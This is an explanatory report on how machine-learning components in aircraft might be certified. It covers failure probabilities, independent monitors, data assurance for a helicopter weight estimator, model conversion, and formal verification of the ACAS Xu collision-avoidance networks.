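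Copies of a component all make the same mistakes. Pilots differ even when they trained at the same school, so when one crew misjudges something, other crews at the airline seldom make the same error that morning. If 500 aircraft carry an identical network that misreads new runway lighting, the error will occur on all of them. Conventional software already has this weakness. In November 2025, Airbus had airlines change the software or hardware of a flight control computer on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. One of them had pitched down without a command, and the company found that intense solar radiation could corrupt the computer's data. Airbus could go back to an older version of the software that it understood, but fixing a learned component may require retraining it, which can also change its behaviour in other situations.

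Satellite navigation is a different kind of shared weakness. Its signals are so faint when they reach an aircraft that a jammer on the ground can drown them in noise, and the receiver loses its position. A spoofer transmits counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a position that is wrong but appears valid. Airline crews near the war in Ukraine and in parts of the Middle East have regularly encountered both jamming and spoofing in recent years. Spoofing has set off terrain warnings in aircraft cruising miles above the ground, changed the time on aircraft clocks and pulled navigation systems off course. Some of these effects continued after the aircraft had left the area. Crews cope by comparing the position with ground beacons, inertial navigation and the controller's radar, and by ignoring warnings they know to be false.

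Jamming is easier for a designer to handle than spoofing, because missing data is easy to detect. Spoofed data can look normal, so a check for unfamiliar inputs may let it through. A landing function that uses satellite position to decide where in the image to look for the runway could then choose the wrong runway. Aircraft also broadcast their satellite position to controllers and to each other, so one spoofer can mislead an AI pilot and an AI controller at the same time, unless the controller's system compares the broadcasts with radar.

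An attacker can also target the learned component itself by corrupting its training data, tampering with an update, or placing a pattern near the runway that makes the network misread the scene. Failure probabilities are of little use against deliberate attacks. A network that fails on one image in a billion is very safe if images arrive by chance, but it isn't safe at all if an attacker has found that image and can show it to the camera. The applicant therefore needs a separate security assessment of what an attacker could reach and change.

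### A landing function in numbers

Suppose the camera-based function makes one landing on each two-hour flight, and no pilot can take over. Steering the aircraft off the runway without warning is then catastrophic, so the maximum allowed probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

If a failure matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA applies the limit to each flight and doesn't let the applicant spread the risk over hours of cruise. The limit for the two-hour flight is therefore 10⁻⁹ per landing, not 2 × 10⁻⁹. That difference is small, since the FAA accepts results within a factor of three as "on the order of" the target. On a ten-hour flight, however, averaging would allow ten times the failure probability per landing.

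Now add an independent monitor, which checks the function's output and commands a climb if it looks wrong. Say that it misses one hazardous output in 1,000. An accident needs both a hazardous output and a miss:

P(accident) = P(hazardous output) × P(monitor misses it, given that output)

With a budget of 10⁻⁹ and a monitor miss rate of 10⁻³, the learned function may produce a hazardous output on at most one landing in a million (10⁻⁶). Without a monitor, the limit would be a thousand times stricter, which is why designers want monitors. The miss rate must also include landings on which the monitor has already failed without anyone noticing. If that happens on one landing in 1,000, the total miss rate roughly doubles and the learned function's limit falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

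This calculation depends on the condition "given that output". Suppose the monitor uses the same camera as the learned function, and 1% of the function's hazardous outputs come from sun glare that blinds both. The monitor misses all of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, so its overall miss rate is about 1.1%. The accident rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per landing, 11 times the budget. If every hazardous output came from a shared cause, the monitor would catch none of them, and the accident rate would be one in a million landings, 1,000 times the budget. A camera fault that could mislead both would also break the single-failure rule, whatever its probability.

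Even with separate cameras, two networks may both fail on a snowy runway if the developers trained them only on pictures without snow. A monitor that works on another principle, such as comparing the flight path with a surveyed runway position and radio altimeter readings, is less likely to fail in the same conditions. The applicant still has to look for common causes of failure, including the satellite receiver that may supply position to both the monitor and the networks.

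The applicant also cannot rely on good weather to lower the average risk. The FAA normally has applicants assume that the conditions an aircraft is designed to meet, such as fog during landing, will occur. A function approved for fog therefore has to meet its safety target in fog.

### From errors per image to failures per flight

A network's 99% accuracy on test images is not a failure rate for landings. Pai tried to connect the two measures for a design of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera films the view ahead, a network looks for "No Entry" signs, and a simple rule decides whether enough images contain a sign to alert the crew.

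It may seem odd to give a fixed network a failure probability at all, since it returns the same answer every time it receives the same image. The chance lies in which images arrive. Pai defines the failure probability by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ P(x), over every input x for which the answer is wrong

The failure probability therefore applies to a network only in a particular environment. If an airline uses the same network at airports with different signs, the probability changes. For the figure to be meaningful, an applicant has to state the operational design domain, which is the range of conditions in which the applicant claims the system works.

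Pai started from the hazard. A missing alert is only minor, because the pilots are still looking out of the window, so the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. After dividing this among the possible causes and allowing for two signs per flight, the network and its decision rule could miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the network misses seven or more. If each miss is independent, like a coin toss, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

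P(at least 7 misses in 12) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here p is the chance of missing the sign in one image, and C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The limit corresponds to p = 0.124. Pai set the requirement at 0.1, which by this formula gives about one missed sign in 20,000. So it seems a system could be wrong very rarely even if its network is wrong on a tenth of its images.

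But the images are not independent. At 30 knots, the highest taxiing speed in the example, the system has little more than a second to detect the sign after allowing for the distance needed to react and brake, so the 12 images are nearly the same. If glare hides the sign in the first, it probably hides it in the rest. A network could detect nine signs out of ten in every image but miss the tenth in all of them. It would still miss the sign in 10% of images, but the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Counting missed images doesn't distinguish this network from one whose errors are scattered.

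If the formula were taken at face value for a more serious hazard, a network that misses 2% of images would come in just under 10⁻⁹. Nobody should let an aircraft land itself on that basis, because a single patch of glare could last through all 12 images.

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, but argues that the formula can still set requirements as long as nobody uses it to prove that the system meets them. This is reasonable only if the applicant also tests the complete system on realistic sequences of images, because a network can meet the per-image requirement while the complete system fails its own. The example is also easier than most because it leaves out false alerts and assumes a working camera with no confusing signs in view. It covers only the warning to the crew, not the automatic braking.

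No agreed standard exists to replace it. Pai includes network errors in the safety calculation, which departs from current practice for software. The joint industry committees working on a standard had not published one when he wrote. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still recommends developing standards specific to AI and finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

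### As safe as a crew, or as safe as equipment?

Supporters of AI pilots often argue that a machine should only have to be safer than the people it replaces. The aviation term for this is an equivalent level of safety, which means that a new way of operating must be at least as safe as the old one. The alternative is to treat the machine like any other equipment and apply the limits in the table.

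The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose, for illustration, that crews cause one fatal landing accident in ten million landings and a machine would cause half as many. The machine would pass the first test, since rejecting it would lead to more deaths. It would fail the second, because its rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ is 50 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition.

The case for the first test is that passengers care whether they arrive, not whether a person or a computer made the fatal mistake. It also seems unfair to demand a billion-hour record from the machine when nobody ever set a numerical standard for pilots. However, the comparison requires knowing how often crews rescue a flight, which nobody has counted. An average can also hide a new danger, because a machine with half as many accidents overall might still have several in one week among aircraft with the same software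 update.

The equipment test fits the existing rules, and authorities have been willing to extend it to new kinds of aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA planned to apply 10⁻⁹ per hour to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas. But the test is not simply stricter than one based on a crew's accident rate, because its limit applies to a single failure condition, while the accident rate covers everything that goes wrong on a flight. If an aircraft actually had 100 catastrophic conditions and each occurred as often as the rules allow, system failures alone would cause 0.2 fatal accidents per million two-hour flights, more than twice the 2025 rate from all causes by Airbus's count. Airliners do better than this because their systems usually fail less often than the limits allow. A design that only just met every limit could make flying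 more dangerous.

The equipment test also covers only the failure conditions that someone has listed. An applicant who wants to remove a pilot therefore needs to meet the equipment limits for each listed failure and pass a comparison with real crews for the whole flight, including situations that nobody listed.

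## Specifying and training a learned component so that it can be approved

Once the safety assessment has set limits for a learned component, its developers have to show that they built it with enough care. For conventional airborne software they would follow DO-178C, which requires them to trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests reached. They can do both for the code that runs a neural network, but they would learn almost nothing about how the network will behave.

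### Why the software standard fits badly

The code for a neural network is short because it repeats the same arithmetic for each layer. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. If a runway detector was trained without pictures of snow, coverage testing won't reveal the gap, because there is no unreached branch to find.

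Tracing requirements doesn't help much either. A reviewer can trace the multiplication code to a requirement to multiply, but the weights determine the system's behaviour. Developers also tend to choose machine learning for tasks where nobody can write detailed requirements, such as recognising a runway in every kind of light. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, described these gaps in 2021 and concluded that existing methods were not enough on their own.

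Learning assurance therefore needs a different development process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements leading down to the code and tests leading back up. In 2020, a joint project by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean extended the V to a W. In the first half of the W, developers turn the requirements into data, train a model and verify it on their own computers. In the second half, they rebuild the model for the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

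*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) applies this process to a network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off. Helicopters have no sensor for this, so operators add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and load to get a deliberately pessimistic total. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and help mechanics judge how much life a part has left. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research laboratory ONERA, assumes that the safety assessment gives the network assurance level C, which corresponds to major failure conditions.

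### Stating where the component will work

The developers first define the operational design domain. The weight estimator receives 25 readings, half a second apart, of 14 flight parameters such as speed, altitude and engine power. Its domain sets a minimum and maximum for each parameter. The developers may narrow a range if they have too little data for part of it or if the network performs badly there. Simple rules mark the estimate as invalid whenever a reading falls outside the domain.

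The domain matters so much because it partly replaces the traceability of ordinary code. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of EASA's proposed third issue of its concept paper, EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Although the developer can't trace an output to a specific rule, they can say that the input lay within the declared conditions.

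This step most often fails on combinations of values. Altitude, speed and engine power may each be within range while together they describe a take-off that no helicopter in the data made, and the rules would still mark the estimate as valid. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) separate the ranges of the parameters from the relations between them. They consider some of these relations almost impossible to define in advance, such as those that depend on the weather.

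Their solution is to derive the domain from recorded data. The method places a small bell-shaped zone around each recorded condition and accepts a new condition only if it lies close enough to the recorded ones. If the resulting domain includes a condition known to be outside it, the method shrinks the nearest zones until that condition is excluded. An unfamiliar combination of values then falls outside the domain even if each value is normal on its own.

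However, if a developer defines the domain from the data, the data will automatically cover it, so that coverage can't show that the data is complete. Someone who knows helicopter operations still has to list the conditions the aircraft will meet and compare that list with the data.

Valot and colleagues also plan a second detector to catch gaps in the domain. It would learn what normal inputs look like and flag unusual ones. It would learn without labelled answers, a technique that the draft industry standard does not yet cover, so there is no agreed way to get it approved.

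### Collecting and labelling the data

The domain determines which helicopters and sensors the data must cover, how many take-offs are needed in each kind of condition, and how accurate the labels must be. Under EASA's objectives, developers must write these requirements down and verify the data against them. They must also record how they produced each version of the model, from raw data to final weights, so that an investigator can trace an odd result to its source.

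Airbus used data from helicopters in service around the world. Such data includes real sensor noise and real piloting, which a simulator may get wrong. But it covers only the flights customers made. They may seldom have taken off near maximum weight from a high mountain site on a hot day, which is when a warning system most needs a good estimate.

Labels are a harder problem because the helicopter has no sensor that measures its weight. Suppose developers calculate the labels from operators' records, and operators enter 80 kg for each passenger when the real average, with equipment, is 95 kg. With eight passengers, the label is 120 kg too low. The network learns this error but still scores well in testing because the test data contains the same error. The error shows up only if someone weighs a loaded helicopter and compares the result with the label.

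Runway images have a similar problem, since two people may mark the edge of a snow-covered runway in different places. Developers can have several people label the same images and measure how often the labellers disagree. They may also use AI tools to label images. For AI tools in general, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool might not need qualification if someone independently verifies all of its output. If developers rely on unchecked output for safety work, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

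### Showing that the data is complete and representative

Data is complete if it covers the whole domain, and representative if conditions appear in it about as often as they will in service. A dataset can have one property without the other. A dataset with one mountain take-off in a thousand may match real operations but have far too few mountain take-offs to train or test on. If developers add hundreds more, coverage improves, but the average error on the new dataset no longer predicts the average error in service. They can deal with this by reporting results for each condition separately.

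Measuring completeness is difficult even for the weight estimator. If developers split each of the 14 parameters into three bands (low, medium and high), they get 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, combinations, while the test set has only 2,110 samples. Most of the combinations are physically impossible or never occur, but someone has to identify them. Whether the data looks complete depends largely on the choice of bands, because wider bands hide gaps and narrower ones leave nearly every combination empty.

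When EASA published its guidance in 2024, it expected the methods for meeting its objectives to come from research, early certification projects and industry standards. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the research, a two-year project called Machine Learning Application Approval. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis investigated practical methods for assessing whether data is complete and representative, whether a model generalises, and whether it is robust to small changes in its inputs. The project gives applicants methods to consider, but it can't determine which bands they should use or how many mountain take-offs are enough.

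### Training, and testing on unseen data

The developers train the network on one part of the data and test it on another. If the network has merely memorised the training flights, its error will be small on those and larger on the test flights. This check works only if the two parts are independent. If both include flights by the same helicopter, the network may learn that helicopter's quirks, and the weakness will not show until someone tries the network on a different helicopter. Developers can find it earlier by testing on helicopters whose flights were all kept out of the training data.

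Nobody can write down the correct weight for every possible set of readings, so the requirements are statistical. Valot and colleagues require the average error to be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight and the estimates to account for more than 80% of the variation in the true weights. On the test data, the network achieved 1.9% and 84.9%.

Those scores could be partly luck. EASA asks for a quantified bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the model may do on inputs it has not seen. The team used bootstrapping, in which a program draws errors at random from the test results, allowing repeats, to form a new set and computes its average. The program repeats this 10,000 times and measures how much the averages vary. At 99% confidence, the average error stayed below 2.0%, within the 3.15% limit the team had set for unseen data.

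The team also calculated how many test samples it needed to know the average error to within 5%, using a standard formula:

n > (2.576 × σ / (0.05 × average error))²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and 2.576 corresponds to 99% confidence. The published answer is 1,811 samples, slightly fewer than the 2,110 available. But with the published σ of 0.05 and an average error of 0.019, the formula gives about 18,400. The two inputs are probably in different units. If σ is a fraction of the range between empty and maximum weight, the average error in the same unit would be about 0.06, which gives roughly the published answer. The bootstrap result also fits this explanation. A certification reviewer would still have to ask which units were used, because the test set is large enough if the units differ but about nine times too small if they are the same.

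Even a correct calculation covers only flights similar to those in the test set. Bootstrapping doesn't remove this limit, because it reuses the same results. A good average can also hide a few dangerous cases. Suppose the estimate is off by 15% for the 2% of take-offs that are from mountain sites, and by 1.6% for the rest. The average error is still 1.9%, so the network passes.

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on an earlier version of the estimator. That version's largest error on 4,288 samples was about ten times its average error, and its estimates were slightly too low on average. For a terrain warning, a low estimate is probably worse than a high one, because the system may assume a climb that the helicopter can't achieve. Today's figure is deliberately pessimistic to avoid this. An average of absolute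 errors treats both directions alike, so an applicant should set separate limits for underestimates and for the largest error.

### Freezing the model and moving it to the aircraft

After the tests, the developers freeze the weights and export the network to a file that describes its operations independently of the training software. In the helicopter project, the weights are stored separately from the code, so Airbus can retrain the network without changing the code. The computer checks at power-up that the weight file is intact. To keep new weights from producing numbers too large for the code to handle, the team limits their total size to that of the weights before training.

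The second half of the W can force changes to the first. The original network used exponential functions, which are slow on an aircraft computer, and other functions with no upper limit, whose results could overflow. The team replaced them with simple functions that clip every value to between 0 and 1, then proved mathematically that the intermediate results fit the computer's number formats. But this changes what the network computes, so the network may no longer meet its accuracy requirement and may need more training. If a developer makes such a change after testing and does not repeat the tests, the evidence does not apply to the network installed on the aircraft.

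A smaller change comes from rounding. Training computers and aircraft computers may store numbers with different precision or add them in a different order. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) made it a fundamental requirement that the transfer must not lose the performance guarantees established in development. The 2025 study derives a tolerance from a simple inequality:

error of converted model ≤ error of trained model + difference between the two models

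The earlier estimator had an average error of 0.053 in the model's own units, and the designer allowed 0.07, so the conversion could add at most 0.017. Other accuracy measures were stricter, and the strictest allowed a difference of 0.008 on any sample.

On an aircraft processor with ordinary 32-bit numbers, the largest difference was less than a millionth. A standard 16-bit format also passed, with a difference of 0.003. Another 16-bit format, which keeps fewer digits, failed with a difference of 0.02, as did 12-bit whole numbers. So a developer who chooses a compact format to save memory or time can lose accuracy established in the first half of the process.

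In 2026 the team chose a stricter test that required the converted model to give exactly the same output as the trained one. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format passed. In the ninth, the compiler had used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step and so rounds once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting fixed this. The difference itself was harmless, but it appeared even though nobody had changed the network or the processor. This is why EASA wants a new impact analysis whenever the computer or its development tools change.

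Both studies compared the models only on a sample of inputs, which could miss an overflow that occurs only at an extreme altitude. Valot and colleagues warned in 2025 that EASA's objective, which limits this check to the test set, may not be sufficient. Developers also have to show that the converted model is fast enough. The team measured running times against a limit of one millisecond, but a full certification project would need the worst-case time, including delays caused by other programs on the same processor.

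### What the guidance covers so far

No published standard covers this whole process. The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, created in 2019, is writing one, designated both ARP6983 and ED-324. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited public comment from August to mid-September. At that time the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. EUROCAE's annual report, published that month, still counted ED-324 among its unfinished standards (EUROCAE, 2026), and the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

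The draft covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic systems. It is limited to supervised learning with weights that stay fixed in service, and excludes information security and human factors. It goes no higher than assurance level C, or the equivalent for air traffic software. EASA's 2024 guidance has the same limit for aircraft, and a developer can't claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

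The limit on assurance levels is the biggest obstacle to replacing a pilot. A landing function with nobody to take over needs level A. The weight estimator is a demanding engineering project even though its developers have only had to assume level C. According to mefby, EASA's proposed third issue would let an applicant lower the required level by one if the system clearly makes flying safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions. Where this applied, it would reduce the evidence required but would not provide a better way to produce it.

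Reinforcement learning is the other large gap, and it matters especially for controllers that choose a sequence of actions. EASA included the technique in the proposed third issue, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026. EUROCAE plans only to analyse what its standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with the analysis due in mid-2027. The committee intends to cover the technique itself in a second issue of the standard.

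The helicopter process does not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because the program generates its own data as it practises. Its developers have no labels to check, so they have to justify the reward and the simulator instead. Whether the data are complete depends on which situations the simulator can produce and which of them the program visits. A program that learns early to avoid a difficult situation may get little practice at escaping from it. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for arguing that machine learning is safe, and demonstrates the result on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without a collision. That is a reasonable first test, but an airliner would be a very large step from it.

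The FAA's 2024 roadmap, by contrast, favoured using existing methods wherever they work and starting with low-risk applications, and the agency has since continued to learn from individual projects. The most developed public example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. In an approved issue paper, the FAA accepted this kind of evidence for use at assurance level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the case favourably, though one of them works for Collins.

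The Collins project shows that an applicant can get a network through the existing approval system, but it is an unusually easy case. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which can presumably supply the right answer for any input the developers want to test, so they can produce as many correctly labelled examples as they need. No such algorithm exists for finding a runway in a camera image, which is part of the reason for using a network there.

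### Whether a good process makes a good product

An applicant could follow every step, document every dataset and still produce a network that misreads a snowy runway. Records of careful development do not establish how the network will behave, which is what passengers depend on. The usual reply is that conventional software has the same problem. DO-178C does not prove that a program is free of errors, and the flight control software on Qantas 72 had a hidden flaw.

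The reply is right, but it doesn't justify equal trust. After Qantas 72, investigators could identify the 1.2-second rule and explain which inputs it failed to handle. With a network, they might reproduce the wrong answer without finding any rule to correct. Decades of service also give authorities some evidence that software built under conventional development assurance is usually safe. Learning assurance has no comparable record, and a record from advisory functions at level D would not be enough to support a landing function at level A.

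The committee seems to accept part of the objection. In the 2025 presentation, it describes its approach as performance-based as well as process-based, and justifies the limit at level C partly by the uncertainty of a new technology. It also calls a deployed model either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For the weight estimator, "correct" can only mean that its errors meet the statistical requirements, since every individual estimate may be somewhat wrong. A model can meet those requirements and still be unsafe if they leave out a dangerous kind of error. The applicant therefore also needs direct evidence about the finished network when no pilot is there to catch its mistakes, however careful the process was.

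## Verifying a learned controller before flight

A test runs a network on one input at a time, so even a million tests leave inputs untested. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a region at once. It works well enough on small networks that take in a few numbers to find real errors. It is much harder to apply to a whole encounter between aircraft, or to a network that takes in camera images.

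### What a proof about a network states

Someone first has to choose a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y. The question is then whether

N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

where N(x) is the network's output for the input x. For a collision avoidance network, X might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y every output that orders a turn. A program called a verifier searches for an input in X whose output falls outside Y. If it finds one, the developers have a counterexample that they can run and study. If it establishes that none exists, they have a proof. It may also run out of time, and then they know no more than before.

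The proof applies only to X and Y as written. The verifier does not check whether the outputs in Y are safe or whether X includes every situation that matters.

### Why exact proofs become expensive

Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the output is safe if y is at most 1.5.

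Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Adding them gives an upper bound of 2 on y, which is too high to prove the property. The bound is loose because the calculation includes the impossible case where h₁ and h₂ both equal 1.

Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is below x₂, then h₁ is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁. Both differences are at most 1 and the two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

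Verifying a ReLU network is hard because of the number of possible cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every such network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

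Real networks are often easier than the worst case. In the example, a single comparison of x₁ with x₂ settled both ReLUs. Verifiers can also start from better bounds. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never exceeds (z + 1)/2. Using this for both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the proof needs no cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, carries linear bounds like these through a whole network and, where the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. The tool won again in 2026.

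### ACAS Xu: a table becomes 45 networks

Researchers have learned most of what they know about proofs for neural networks in aviation from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Like the rest of that family, it looks up its advice in a precomputed table of scores. The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table scores five advisories, and the system issues the best one. One advisory is "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and the other four are weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

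The original table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version thinned to 120 million combinations of inputs, which still needed more than 2 gigabytes. They estimated that older avionics could accept about 120 megabytes, so they trained a network to reproduce the scores, penalizing errors more heavily if they could change which advisory ranked best. The network took up 2.4 megabytes.

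The network chose a different advisory from the table in about 2% of cases, but it did better in simulation. Across 1.5 million encounters, it had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. (A near mid-air collision means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.) The team's explanation is that the network's output varies smoothly between the table's entries, whereas the table system uses the nearest entry.

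But the network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The team replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. At first the networks had more near collisions than the table, partly because the table contained an abrupt penalty that they reproduced badly. The team took the penalty out of the training data, added it back after the networks' calculation, and adjusted the training again. The final networks had 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters, and an updated table had 1.472. Over the 10 million encounters in that simulation, the difference is about 21 near collisions, which could be due to chance.

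On average, the networks were about as safe as the table. But an average can't rule out a terrible advisory in a single encounter, so Julian and colleagues suggested using formal verification to do that.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues built their verifier, Reluplex, and tested it on the 45 networks. They first compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems. Reluplex solved each in 93 seconds or less, while none of the others solved more than three within four hours. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It allows a ReLU's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then corrects these inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated corrections fail. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of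 the rest.

The team then checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" keeps a good score if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| Strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
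| "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Never a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The violation was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory for a distant, slow intruder, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The team judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample can therefore mean that the requirement is wrong.

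The proofs also cover much less than their descriptions suggest. In the formal version of "straight ahead and approaching", the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more. They will meet in less than a second, which is too soon for a turn of 3 degrees per second to help. The "near" intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, which is inside the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision. These distances and speeds were reasonable for demonstrating an algorithm, but in a safety case the properties would have to cover the period when turning still helps, and a reviewer would have to read the numbers as well as the descriptions.

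Newer tools have made such checks routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that still includes the ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark. The time limits for all the questions in a benchmark can total no more than six hours. Since its R2026a software release, MathWorks has offered engineers the check as a packaged example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

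### From one advisory to a whole encounter

A network could satisfy every property in the table and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because an encounter involves a long series of advisories. Every second, the network chooses an advisory, the aircraft responds, and the inputs change. To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyse the network and the motion of both aircraft as one closed loop.

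The usual method, reachability analysis, starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, calculates a set that contains every state the aircraft could be in one step later, and repeats this until the encounter is over. The calculated sets are usually somewhat too large, and the excess can build up, so after a minute of simulated flight they may include collisions that could never happen.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards instead. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were closing vertically. For each group, they calculated which states one second earlier would have led there under the network's advisories. They repeated this until no earlier state was left or the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart, outside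 the system's range. If they reached that distance, they had found a complete encounter that ended in a near collision. They rounded the inputs to a grid to keep the calculation finite, so they only had to run the network at each grid point.

Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, the search usually found a near collision in less than a minute. They also confirmed that the original networks, without rounding, had the same failures.

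In one of these encounters, the intruder was catching up from behind and the aircraft was already moving clear of its path when the system ordered a turn that took the aircraft back into the intruder's way. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, just as the measured direction to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean "directly behind" but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A third failure looked more like a design limit, because a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range and was still hit. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining.

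They did get a proof when they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. But it applies only to the version with rounded inputs, and only to speeds faster than airliners normally cruise, since 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots. At 964 feet per second, the original networks failed again.

Random simulation would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million random encounters at constant altitude, but only about one per 21 million when the aircraft were also closing vertically. In 150 million simulations at constant altitude, they found no failure in which the controlled aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. But the backward search gives no probabilities. It proves that the turn back into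 the intruder's path can happen, but an applicant who must meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour also needs to know how often it would happen in real traffic.

### Comparing the network with its table

Unlike most learned controllers, ACAS Xu has a table that gives the right answer for every entry, so developers can compare the network with all of them. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, made this comparison for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one that orders turns and one that orders climbs and descents. The turning version has 40 networks with 53,792 grid points each. Wherever a network gave the wrong advisory, the team stored the right one in a small lookup table to correct it. They call the combination of networks and lookup table a Safety Net, which is unrelated to the last-resort warnings of the same name in air traffic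 control.

In the best designs, the networks were right on at least 97% of the points. The turning system, including the stored corrections, shrank by a factor of almost 1,000. Christensen and colleagues describe its outputs as 100% correct, meaning that the outputs match the original table at every grid point.

Real aircraft will nearly always be between grid points. The match also holds there if the system first rounds its inputs to the grid, or if a verifier checks the whole region around each point. An earlier version of the idea checked 304,000 such regions, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude. Scale is another problem, because the full ACAS X specifications have up to 10,000 times as many states as these simplified systems. Even a perfect copy of the table would reproduce any flaws in it, so the applicant still needs a closed-loop analysis.

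### How large a network the tools can handle

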